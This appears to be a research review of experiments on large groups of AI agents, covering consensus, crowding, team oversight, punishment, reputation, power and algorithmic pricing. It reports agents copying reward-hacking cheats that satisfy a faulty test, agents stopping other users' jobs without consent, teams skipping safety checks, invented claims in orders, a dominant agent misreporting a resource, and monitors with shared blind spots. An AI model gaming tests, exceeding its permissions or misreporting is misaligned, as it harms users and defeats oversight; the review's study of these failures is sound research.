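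No lasting majority forms if β is below 1, and if β is slightly above 1, a majority forms but some agents keep straying from it. At β = 1.5, for example, a large group settles with about 93% of its members on one label. Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach complete agreement, because they have more agents who might stray. When everyone else holds the same label, an agent still picks the other one with a probability of roughly e^(–2β). To keep the number of straying agents in a group of *N* to about one or fewer at a time, β must be at least half the natural logarithm of *N*. An agent must then follow a unanimous group about 97% of the time if the group has 30 members, and 99.9% of the time if it has 1,000.

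For most models, the majority force also became weaker in larger groups. The critical size is the group size at which the force drops below the level needed for complete agreement. Beyond that size, the expected time to reach agreement grows exponentially, so in practice the group never fully agrees.

| Model | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
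| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement in groups of 50. Across models, the critical size rose roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks of different lengths, so trouble counting long lists does not seem to explain the limits.

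All these models date from 2023 and 2024. If the trend has continued, current models could agree in much larger groups, but De Marzo and colleagues did not test any of them. The evidence at the largest sizes is also limited, because they timed only one run of 1,000 agents with GPT-4 Turbo.

De Marzo says in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The choice had no right answer, so following the majority could do no harm. When one option is better, the same tendency can lead a group to settle unanimously on the worse one. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* also describes this danger.

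### Agreeing on one number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported much less success with far smaller groups in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026). They gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents all propose a number at the same time, explain their choice, read the other proposals and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds only if all its agents end with the same number and that number was one of the starting numbers. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another.

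Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failed runs ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result. The choice of model mattered more than group size, with success rates of 67% for Qwen3-14B and 16% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. When the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, Qwen3-14B's success rate fell from 75% to 59%, even though there were none.

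The task differs from De Marzo and colleagues' in three ways that make agreement harder. First, there are many more options. Sixteen agents start with about 14 different numbers, so at first there is no majority to follow, whereas with two labels a chance imbalance soon creates one. Second, all the agents move at once. If two agents hold 12 and 30 and each tries to accommodate the other, they may swap numbers. When agents move one at a time, each can see what the previous one did. Third, the agents must notice that they have agreed and vote to stop, while De Marzo and colleagues checked for agreement themselves.

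Berdoz and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unknown which matter most. They also used only two small models from one family. Their results therefore do not contradict De Marzo and colleagues' finding that capable models can agree in large groups when the task is simple. In both studies, more capable models did better and agreement was harder to reach in larger groups.

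### Conventions that form in pairs

Agents can also develop a common convention without seeing the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with the naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they do not. Agents remember their last five meetings, and over time the population may settle on one word. The group size, as the term is used for social dilemmas, is always two, and the experiment varies the population size.

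Calling a language model for every choice would be impractical in a large population, so Flint and colleagues measured each model's strategy in advance. Each of the two agents in a meeting picks one of two words, so a meeting has four possible outcomes. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers put each memory into a prompt and recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. The simulated agents then chose words at random according to these probabilities, which made it practical to simulate populations of 10,000 or more. The results closely matched those of smaller experiments that called the models directly.

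Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but larger populations settled on "African" more often.

| Population size | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a majority vote, a slight individual tendency can become a near certainty for the group. If each voter independently prefers one word with probability 0.55, that word wins a majority 57% of the time with three voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. In a small population of models, a few lucky early choices can determine which word wins, but in a large one luck averages out and the word the models tend to choose wins.

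Flint and colleagues tested four models and eleven word pairs. The population size above which the outcome was certain ranged from 2, for Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White". The winning word also depended on the model. For the pair "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly the same initial preferences.

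In one case, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tested only one agent, or a group of five, would therefore have predicted the wrong outcome for larger populations. Llama's choices depend on what an agent remembers as well as its initial preference, and an agent with a mixed history may favour a different word from one with no history. Small populations often settle before such histories have much influence. A simple vote could not produce the reversal, because it only strengthens the voters' initial preference.

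Llama populations above a certain size failed to agree on a word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Large populations did agree in nearly all other cases, which seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding of a critical size. Besides the reward for matching, the studies differ in what agents see and what counts as agreement.

| Study | What an agent sees | What counts as agreement | Effect of adding agents |
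|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | Everyone's current label | Every agent holds the same label | Agreement fails above a critical size |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Everyone's proposals and reasons | All hold the same starting number and two thirds vote to stop | Success falls between 4 and 16 agents |
| Flint and colleagues | Its own last five meetings | 98% of recent meetings produce a match | Agreement usually survives and its content becomes predictable |

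De Marzo and colleagues require every agent to agree, however large the group, while Flint and colleagues allow more mismatches in a larger population. Agents in the naming game also consult only five meetings at any population size, so a larger population doesn't give them more to process. An everyday convention, such as a standard file format, may need only the looser agreement that Flint and colleagues require.

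### Copies that crowd the same option

Agreement is harmful when agents need to divide limited capacity between them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads each day. Travel time on a road was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave every agent 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch. With the warning, about 96% of the agents took the road that had been more crowded, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

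Self-interest cannot explain this result. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching roads if no other agent switched. The crowding continued for 100 rounds even though the agents saw their own travel times from the previous five days.

The number of agents made little difference. Groups of 20 agents averaged 96 minutes with the warning, about the same as groups of 50. If agents chose independently at random, larger groups should do slightly better, because chance imbalances even out. The expected average for *N* agents would be 60 + 40/*N* minutes, or 62 minutes for 20 agents, 60.8 for 50 and almost exactly 60 for a thousand. Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged 62 minutes, with some people consistently following the tip and others consistently avoiding it.

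Copies of one model can lose the advantage of large numbers in two ways. They may all lean towards the same option, as they did after the warning, and then adding more copies changes nothing. Or they may all switch options at the same time. When the agents received no message, nearly all of them changed roads every day, and they averaged 96 minutes.

Even a weak correlation between agents' choices can cancel most of the benefit of having many agents. By a standard formula, if the choices of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the share choosing an option fluctuates as much as it would among *N*/(1 + (*N* – 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 agents are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and a million to about ten.

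Models differ in how strongly they respond to a shared message. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini used more reasoning, the warning still added time, but the average stayed at 70 to 75 minutes. Greater capability does not guarantee shorter times, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone.

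Giving agents different information reduced the crowding. In groups of 20, the average was 71 minutes when all the agents received the previous day's travel times and 95 when all received the warning. When 5 agents received the warning and 15 received the travel times, the average fell to 65. Agents that received the warning tended to avoid the emptier road, while those that received the travel times tended to choose it, so their errors partly cancelled.

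Ezaki and colleagues tested this more directly in their server experiment, which had nine jobs, six places on server A and two on server B. For identical agents that can't coordinate, the best strategy is to choose A with probability 0.74, which would complete 7.4 jobs on average. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol all chose A and completed six jobs. The table shows how the unexplained numbers changed the results.

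| Numbers given to the nine agents | Jobs completed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The same number for all nine | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| A different number for each | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol's groups did worse with a shared number because all nine agents responded to it in much the same way. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A, as before, and the other seven sent most requests to B, which could process only two. The researchers used the same 24 numbers when they gave members of a group different ones, so only the assignment of the numbers changed.

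*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, helps explain this. Agents in groups of four decided separately whether to take part in a task, and each group did best when only some of its members took part. The agents tended to read an identifier as a number and compare it with a threshold. When all four had the same identifier, they made the same decision. When each had a private random number, the group did about as well as if its members had chosen independently.

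Giving agents different numbers does not help every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever number it received, until an explicit rule told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A. Groups then completed about 7.5 jobs. Telling Haiku agents how many others were competing with them had no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the requests that included a number.

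The number of jobs lost to crowding depends on how the number of agents compares with the available capacity. If every agent chooses A, six agents lose no jobs, seven complete one fewer than they could have, and eight or more complete two fewer. Ezaki and colleagues compared groups of six and nine Haiku agents. All the agents chose A at both sizes, but only the groups of nine lost jobs. A service could therefore work in a small test and fail with more agents, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

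People who rely on similar agents may also fare worse than people who act for themselves. When 15 agents shared the two roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

### Cheating that spreads between neighbours

Agents can also become more alike by copying one another. In the simulations of payoff-based imitation, users switched to assistants that earned more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy rule-breaking when they see it. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. In Vaid's programming problems, one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbid writing code just to satisfy a test, and tell an agent that cannot complete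 the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheats by writing code that produces the wrong answer the test expects.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. In each round, an agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, the share of agents that cheated was 30% when the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

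Being in a large team did not by itself lead agents to cheat. With no earlier work to look at, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 did in teams of seven. In an earlier experiment with teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced this cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

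Size can still matter because a larger team is more likely to include an agent that starts cheating. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, at least one will do so in 7% of teams of seven and 92% of teams of 256. How far the cheating then spreads depends on how many agents can see it. In Vaid's networks, only six neighbours saw an agent's code, but in a team with one shared record, every agent could see it.

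The agents may have copied a cheat because it showed them how to pass the test, or because they took it as a sign that cheating was allowed. Both explanations have some support. When the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. But when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. The cheating did not always continue, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the large networks.

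The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid ran the large networks with only one model, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about networks of other models or mixtures of them.

Warnings worked much better when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the code is accepted.

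## Experiments on monitoring, identity and unequal power among AI agents

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, but an agent can warn others only about a fault it has looked for. Looking takes effort from the agent that does it but benefits the whole team, so agents may do too little of it.

### Who checks the finished work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coding agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Of the 100 test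 patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, involving a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

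All nine agents had the same goal, so none gained by leaving the checking to others. The outcome still looked much like second-order free-riding. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and, when they did notice missed cases, less likely to try to fix the problem. The table shows how much each change improved on the basic team, averaged across models. The last column gives the part of the improvement that disappears once a statistical model accounts for testing, discovering the harm and attempting a fix.

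| Change to the team | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points | Part explained by checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 74% |
| Named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

One of the eight coding agents served as the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. The specification alone helped modestly, but agents did not test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

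Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap. In the volunteer's dilemma, identical players who cannot agree on who will volunteer may end up with no volunteer. Eight agents who are all responsible face the same problem, which naming a lead removes.

The percentages in the last column may be too high because the language model that judged whether agents had checked and fixed the program had access to each run's final score as well as the transcripts. However, it had to quote evidence for each judgment. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

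### Cheap logs and expensive judgments

A village has to pay a forest guard for every day of work, whereas a web service can count each client's requests automatically. If an offence can be defined exactly in code, such as exceeding a quota, monitoring may cost so little that group size hardly matters.

Other offences require someone to interpret what happened. When the agents studied by Paliskara and colleagues shared a token budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. The log recorded every stopped job but not whether its owner had agreed, so the researchers had a language model judge this from the agents' messages. They did not compare its judgments with people's. Runs with such takeovers also usually completed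 more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a monitor that correctly identified a takeover would still have to decide whether it was wrong.

Reading the records can also take a lot of computation. Running each of 74 scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or about 46 million per scenario. A monitor would need to read far fewer tokens, because the agents process much of the same text repeatedly. But the amount of text may grow much faster than the group, because the number of pairs that can exchange messages rises roughly with the square of the group's size.

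A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks may share their blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it 4% of the time, but two copies that make identical mistakes would both miss it 20% of the time.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Shared blind spots are unlikely to be the main reason, because a single agent or a named lead running on the same model often dealt with the problem. Shared blind spots would matter more for faults that a single agent also misses. The experiments included no reviewers from a different model family, so they do not measure how much a mixed team would gain.

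### Learning to punish

After a monitor finds an offender, someone still has to punish it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten rule-based agents that harvested a shared resource. In each round, every agent picked another at random and inspected it with some probability. If the other had taken more than the group's limit, the inspector could pay to fine it. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined quickly and the resource ran down faster.

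If every agent inspects one other agent at random each round, the chance that someone inspects a particular offender is 65% in a group of ten and still 63% in a group of 256. But one inspection per member may be too few. In Carpenter's experiments with people, fines did not raise contributions when each participant could watch and fine only one other person.

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether agents would learn to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. They used reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and learn to repeat those that earn rewards. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. Punishing took 3 units from the target and 10 from the punisher, who received a reward if the target had defected.

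With a reward of 7 units, the punisher lost 3 overall, and every population ended up defecting without punishing anyone. This happened even though punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation and, in some versions, agents could choose partners by reputation. With a reward of 12 units, the punisher gained 2, and cooperation became common in every version. The reward solved second-order free-riding by bringing in money from outside the game.

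Further runs with 5 to 30 agents gave similar results. When outsiders punished, larger populations cooperated slightly more. When only partners could punish each other, cooperation showed no clear trend with population size. But agents always met in pairs, so the population grew while the number of agents in each game stayed the same. The simulation also assigned two outsiders to judge each pair, so the number of judges rose with the number of games. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite an earlier simulation in which punishment by outsiders produced cooperation among up to 128 agents.

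Agents cooperated more when outsiders did the punishing than when partners did, but the population earned less in total because outsiders kept punishing some agents that had cooperated. A monitor that often makes mistakes can therefore reduce a group's earnings by more than the extra cooperation adds.

### When agents can see who contributed

Making contributions visible might influence agents even if nobody can fine them. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds, in which each agent got back 0.3 of every unit it contributed. Agents saw only the group's average contribution in the anonymous condition and each member's contribution in the public one. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

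Agents typically started by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and with anonymity this share fell by about three percentage points per round. Making contributions public offset nearly all of this decline, and adding one scripted agent that always gave everything had about the same effect. By contrast, people in Andreoni and Petrie's experiment gave no more when they saw individual amounts without photographs.

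Afterwards, each agent played one round with nine strangers. Earlier play alongside scripted contributors generally didn't change how much an agent gave. GPT-4.1 gave little, except after games with both public contributions and two scripted contributors. Hu and colleagues conclude that most agents had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a lasting norm. But the agents carried only a short summary of their beliefs into the last round, so some of what they had learned may have been lost.

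Visibility had the opposite effect in an experiment with a smaller model. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) studied groups of ten agents running on Qwen2.5 7B. Each observation link let one agent see another's past actions, and the number of links ranged from zero to 90, enough for every agent to see every other. In a public goods game where agents got back 0.5 units for each unit they contributed, groups did best with no links, because agents that could see one another copied low contributions. In games where private and collective interests mostly agreed, more links either helped or made little difference.

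The two experiments used different models and rules, so it is unclear why their results differed. Agents may copy the behaviour they can see, whether it is generosity or free-riding. If so, publishing contributions is riskier when agents already contribute little.

Dividing agents into clusters did not limit the damage. Ilami and Heydari compared four arrangements of agents, each with 40 links. In games where private and collective interests conflicted, groups did worst when split into two tight clusters joined by a bridge, achieving 13% to 33% less welfare than under the best arrangement. Clusters protected cooperators in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations, where players copied neighbours who earned more. Ilami and Heydari's Qwen agents could see actions but not earnings, so they could not favour successful neighbours. The poor results from clustering matter for large systems because splitting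 a population into small teams is an obvious way to reduce monitoring.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Agents that can see a partner's past behaviour may also use it to decide how to treat that partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas, three of them two-player games and the fourth a three-player public goods game. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

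With repetition, the same players met again after each round with probability 0.8. With reputation, players received new partners every round and could see what each partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller record also covered the partner's earlier partners, which could help a player tell unprovoked defection from retaliation.

A mediator is a third party that chooses for players who delegate to it, using a rule they know in advance. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did. Under a contract, players agree to pay one another depending on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two cooperators receive 2 each, two defectors receive 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator receives 3 while the cooperator receives 0. If a contract makes every defector pay its partner 2, a player ends with 2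 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does. The players themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

In the simulation of payoff-based imitation, models that earned more took over a larger share of the population. In the table, 0 means all agents defect and 1 means all agents cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after imitation |
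|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, the fuller reputation record, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation among selfish players, but everyone may also defect under any of them. Arrangements that depend on future rounds can support cooperation only if players expect enough of those rounds. In the experiment, models cooperated much more easily under some arrangements than others.

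Imitation raised cooperation under repetition, mediation and contracts because these arrangements rewarded cooperation, and models that did not take advantage of them became less common. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, groups of 64 also played repeatedly, yet imitation left them with very low welfare. Repetition may therefore support cooperation among two or three players but fail in a large group. Tewolde and colleagues could not test reputation in the same way because partners changed every round, leaving no fixed match-ups from which to calculate each model's earnings.

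Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. In a follow-up with the prisoner's dilemma, shorter records worked better than longer ones, perhaps because the models had trouble using long histories. More information about each agent may therefore not help, even when it is accurate and freely available.

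Tewolde and colleagues gave agents accurate records automatically, as did Dasgupta and Musolesi. Outside a simulation, agents might have to rely on reviews or gossip, which can be mistaken or dishonest. If a report has a 5% chance of turning into its opposite each time an agent passes it on, it is right 95% of the time after one step but only 67% after ten. Gossip has to pass through more agents in a large population, so large populations may need a shared record instead.

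### Names that an agent cannot discard

Even a shared record fails if agents can discard their names or use several at once, which is easy because copies and new accounts are so easy to create. Agent identifiers are meant to make this harder. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and linking it to information that others could look up before dealing with the system. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending website login standards so that an agent could prove who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do.

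What an identifier can prevent depends on whether it refers to a single copy of an agent or to the principal running it. Suppose a principal runs 100 copies of an agent and one of them floods a service. If each copy has its own identifier, the other 99 keep clean records, and the principal can replace the offender with another copy. If the identifiers all trace back to the principal, the service can limit the whole group. This works only if the principal cannot easily obtain a second, unconnected identity.

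An identifier that names only the model is less useful for assigning responsibility, because thousands of unrelated users may run the same model. The identifier can help predict behaviour, since copies often act alike, but instructions can change it greatly, as they did in the study by Willis and colleagues. A useful record would therefore also need to show when an agent's instructions changed.

There is still no common place to build in such identifiers. Paliskara and colleagues noted in 2026 that systems in which different users' agents interact have no standard harness, the software that runs agents and connects them to tools. The experiments on visibility, punishment and reputation avoided the problem by fixing each agent's identity for the whole game. They therefore measure how agents behave when names are reliable, but not whether cooperation would survive if agents could change their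 names.

### One agent with more power

An identifier helps less when the other agents cannot restrain the agent it identifies. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what the group leaves. The remainder then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

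In the equal version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it. The table averages the results for six of the eleven models, with five runs per model in each version.

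| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average number of rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 90% | 11.5 |
| Boss | 47% | 8.2 |
| King | 23% | 4.5 |
| King who can misreport the pool | 13% | 3.8 |

Even a selfish king should usually have preserved the pool. Suppose the three other agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20 that round, and the pool returns to its full size. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 but ends the game. A king who waits until the last round to take everything could earn $245 in total. In the runs that lasted to the end, kings running on GPT-4o and o3 behaved much like this, taking little at first and a large share in the last round.

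Misunderstanding the rules does not explain most of the early collapses. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable harvests correctly, yet its groups with a king collapsed within one or two rounds. Across the eleven models, pools did not last as long when the dominant agent took a larger share of what the others had left.

Olson expected large members to help a group because they had a larger stake in it. The king had much more power than the other agents but the same stake in the pool, since each agent received a quarter of what remained. This kind of inequality makes one member more able to do harm without giving it more reason to avoid it. Borah also gave the other agents no way to fine, replace or negotiate with the king, whereas monitors in Ostrom's successful commons answered to the users.

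### Separate agents or one coordinator

Giving one agent control can also help, if that agent serves everybody. Besides the shared token budget, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator with teams of separate agents in three other settings: a queue of code changes waiting to enter a software release, a clinic's appointment calendar, and group food orders or travel bookings. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome in each setting.

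| Shared resource | Agents in a team | One coordinator | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 4–16 | 64% | 30% |
| Release queue | 4 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | 17–52 | 84% | 71% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator respected one user's particular request, such as to order only a side dish, in the final order about twice as often as teams of 4 to 16 agents did across the models tested.

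In the release queue, some changes were worth more than others and not all could be merged in time, so users had unequal stakes. The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, but teams did so less than half the time. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value when agents knew the priority order and a lead announced which change to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

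At the clinic, an agent had to book an urgent patient by moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often offered the urgent patient a later day instead. The teams usually had the information they needed. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them in 80% of the cases the team missed. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than in matched runs with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

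In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading the request they had been sent. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, but that agent had read it beforehand in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any changes, and 73% succeeded when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Only 47% succeeded when just a lead agent could check out, so choosing a leader did not solve the problem of unread messages.

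A coordinator also depends on what users tell it about their stakes. The simulated users described their needs honestly, but real users competing for a budget have reason to exaggerate. In the group orders, an AI judge already found at least one invented claim about a person in more than half of the runs by Claude teams. A coordinator that ranked jobs by users' own descriptions could reward whoever exaggerated most.

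### What these remedies would need in larger groups

Most of these experiments used ten or fewer interacting agents, and none varied group size while keeping the task and incentives the same. For each result, the table gives the largest group tested and a condition that would probably have to hold for the result to apply to hundreds of agents.

| Result | Largest group tested | What a much larger group would need |
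|---|---|---|
| A named lead and a specification restore checking | 9 on software, 12 on consulting proposals | A lead able to test how all the parts work together |
| Rewarded punishment supports cooperation | Pairs drawn from 30 agents | Money for rewards and enough accurate judges |
| Public contributions slow the decline in cooperation | 10 | Agents that can use many records and do not mainly copy free-riders |
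| Repetition, mediators and contracts support cooperation | 3 | Rules that still work when some members refuse or make mistakes |
| A dominant agent causes earlier collapse | 4 | A dominant agent that can still take most of the resource |
| Clear booking rules help separate agents | 52 | Rules that every agent receives and follows |

These conditions can be hard to meet with mediators and contracts. Suppose a mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates to it, and each agent independently does so with probability 0.95. The mediator will cooperate 86% of the time in a group of three, but only 4% of the time in a group of 64. It could instead cooperate on behalf of those who delegate once half the group has joined. But then one agent's decision would rarely determine whether the mediator cooperates, so each agent could gain by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint.

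Oversight by a lead may be easier to extend to larger groups. If one lead can oversee ten agents, a thousand agents need 100 leads, ten more to oversee those, and one at the top, or about 11% more agents. But each lead sees only part of the system. In the sepsis task, an agent that tested only its own part of the program could not find out how many patients the finished program would miss. Someone would still have to test the whole system, however many leads there were.

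When a few agents hold most of the power, the number of powerful agents may matter more than the size of the group. If one agent controls a pool, adding agents without that power does not make it more likely to drain the pool. But if ten agents can each drain the pool, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

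## Evidence from pricing software, web crawlers and agent platforms

Companies' programs already interact in large numbers outside the laboratory. They set prices in the same markets, copy pages from the same websites and post on the same forums. These interactions have real consequences, but nobody chose the number of agents in order to study its effect.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

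Among sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. If this cooperation weakens as more sellers enter the market, customers gain.

Economists often study the problem in a simulated market where each unit costs 1 to supply and a lower price attracts some of the other sellers' customers. The competitive price is the one sellers settle on if each maximises its own profit in a single round. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives 1.33 and 2.05 for four sellers.

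When all sellers charge the monopoly price, the best price cut raises a seller's profit for that round by 22% if it has one rival and by 77% if it has three to take customers from. If the rivals respond by charging the competitive price forever, keeping the monopoly price is at least as profitable as cutting it only if the seller's discount factor is at least 0.39 with one rival, or 0.56 with three.

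*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs would learn not to undercut each other without instructions to cooperate or any way to communicate. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the table with the result.

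After hundreds of thousands of rounds, pairs of programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round, and both prices later climbed back. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average.

| Number of sellers | Share of the possible gain in profit | Entries in each program's table |
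|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 3,375 |
| 3 | 64% | about 50,000 |
| 4 | 56% | over 750,000 |

In the second column, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. Profits decline partly because learning is harder, since a program with a larger table tries each entry less often. When Calvano and colleagues let the programs experiment more, three sellers reached about 75%. Impatience probably doesn't explain the decline, since the programs had a discount factor of 0.95.

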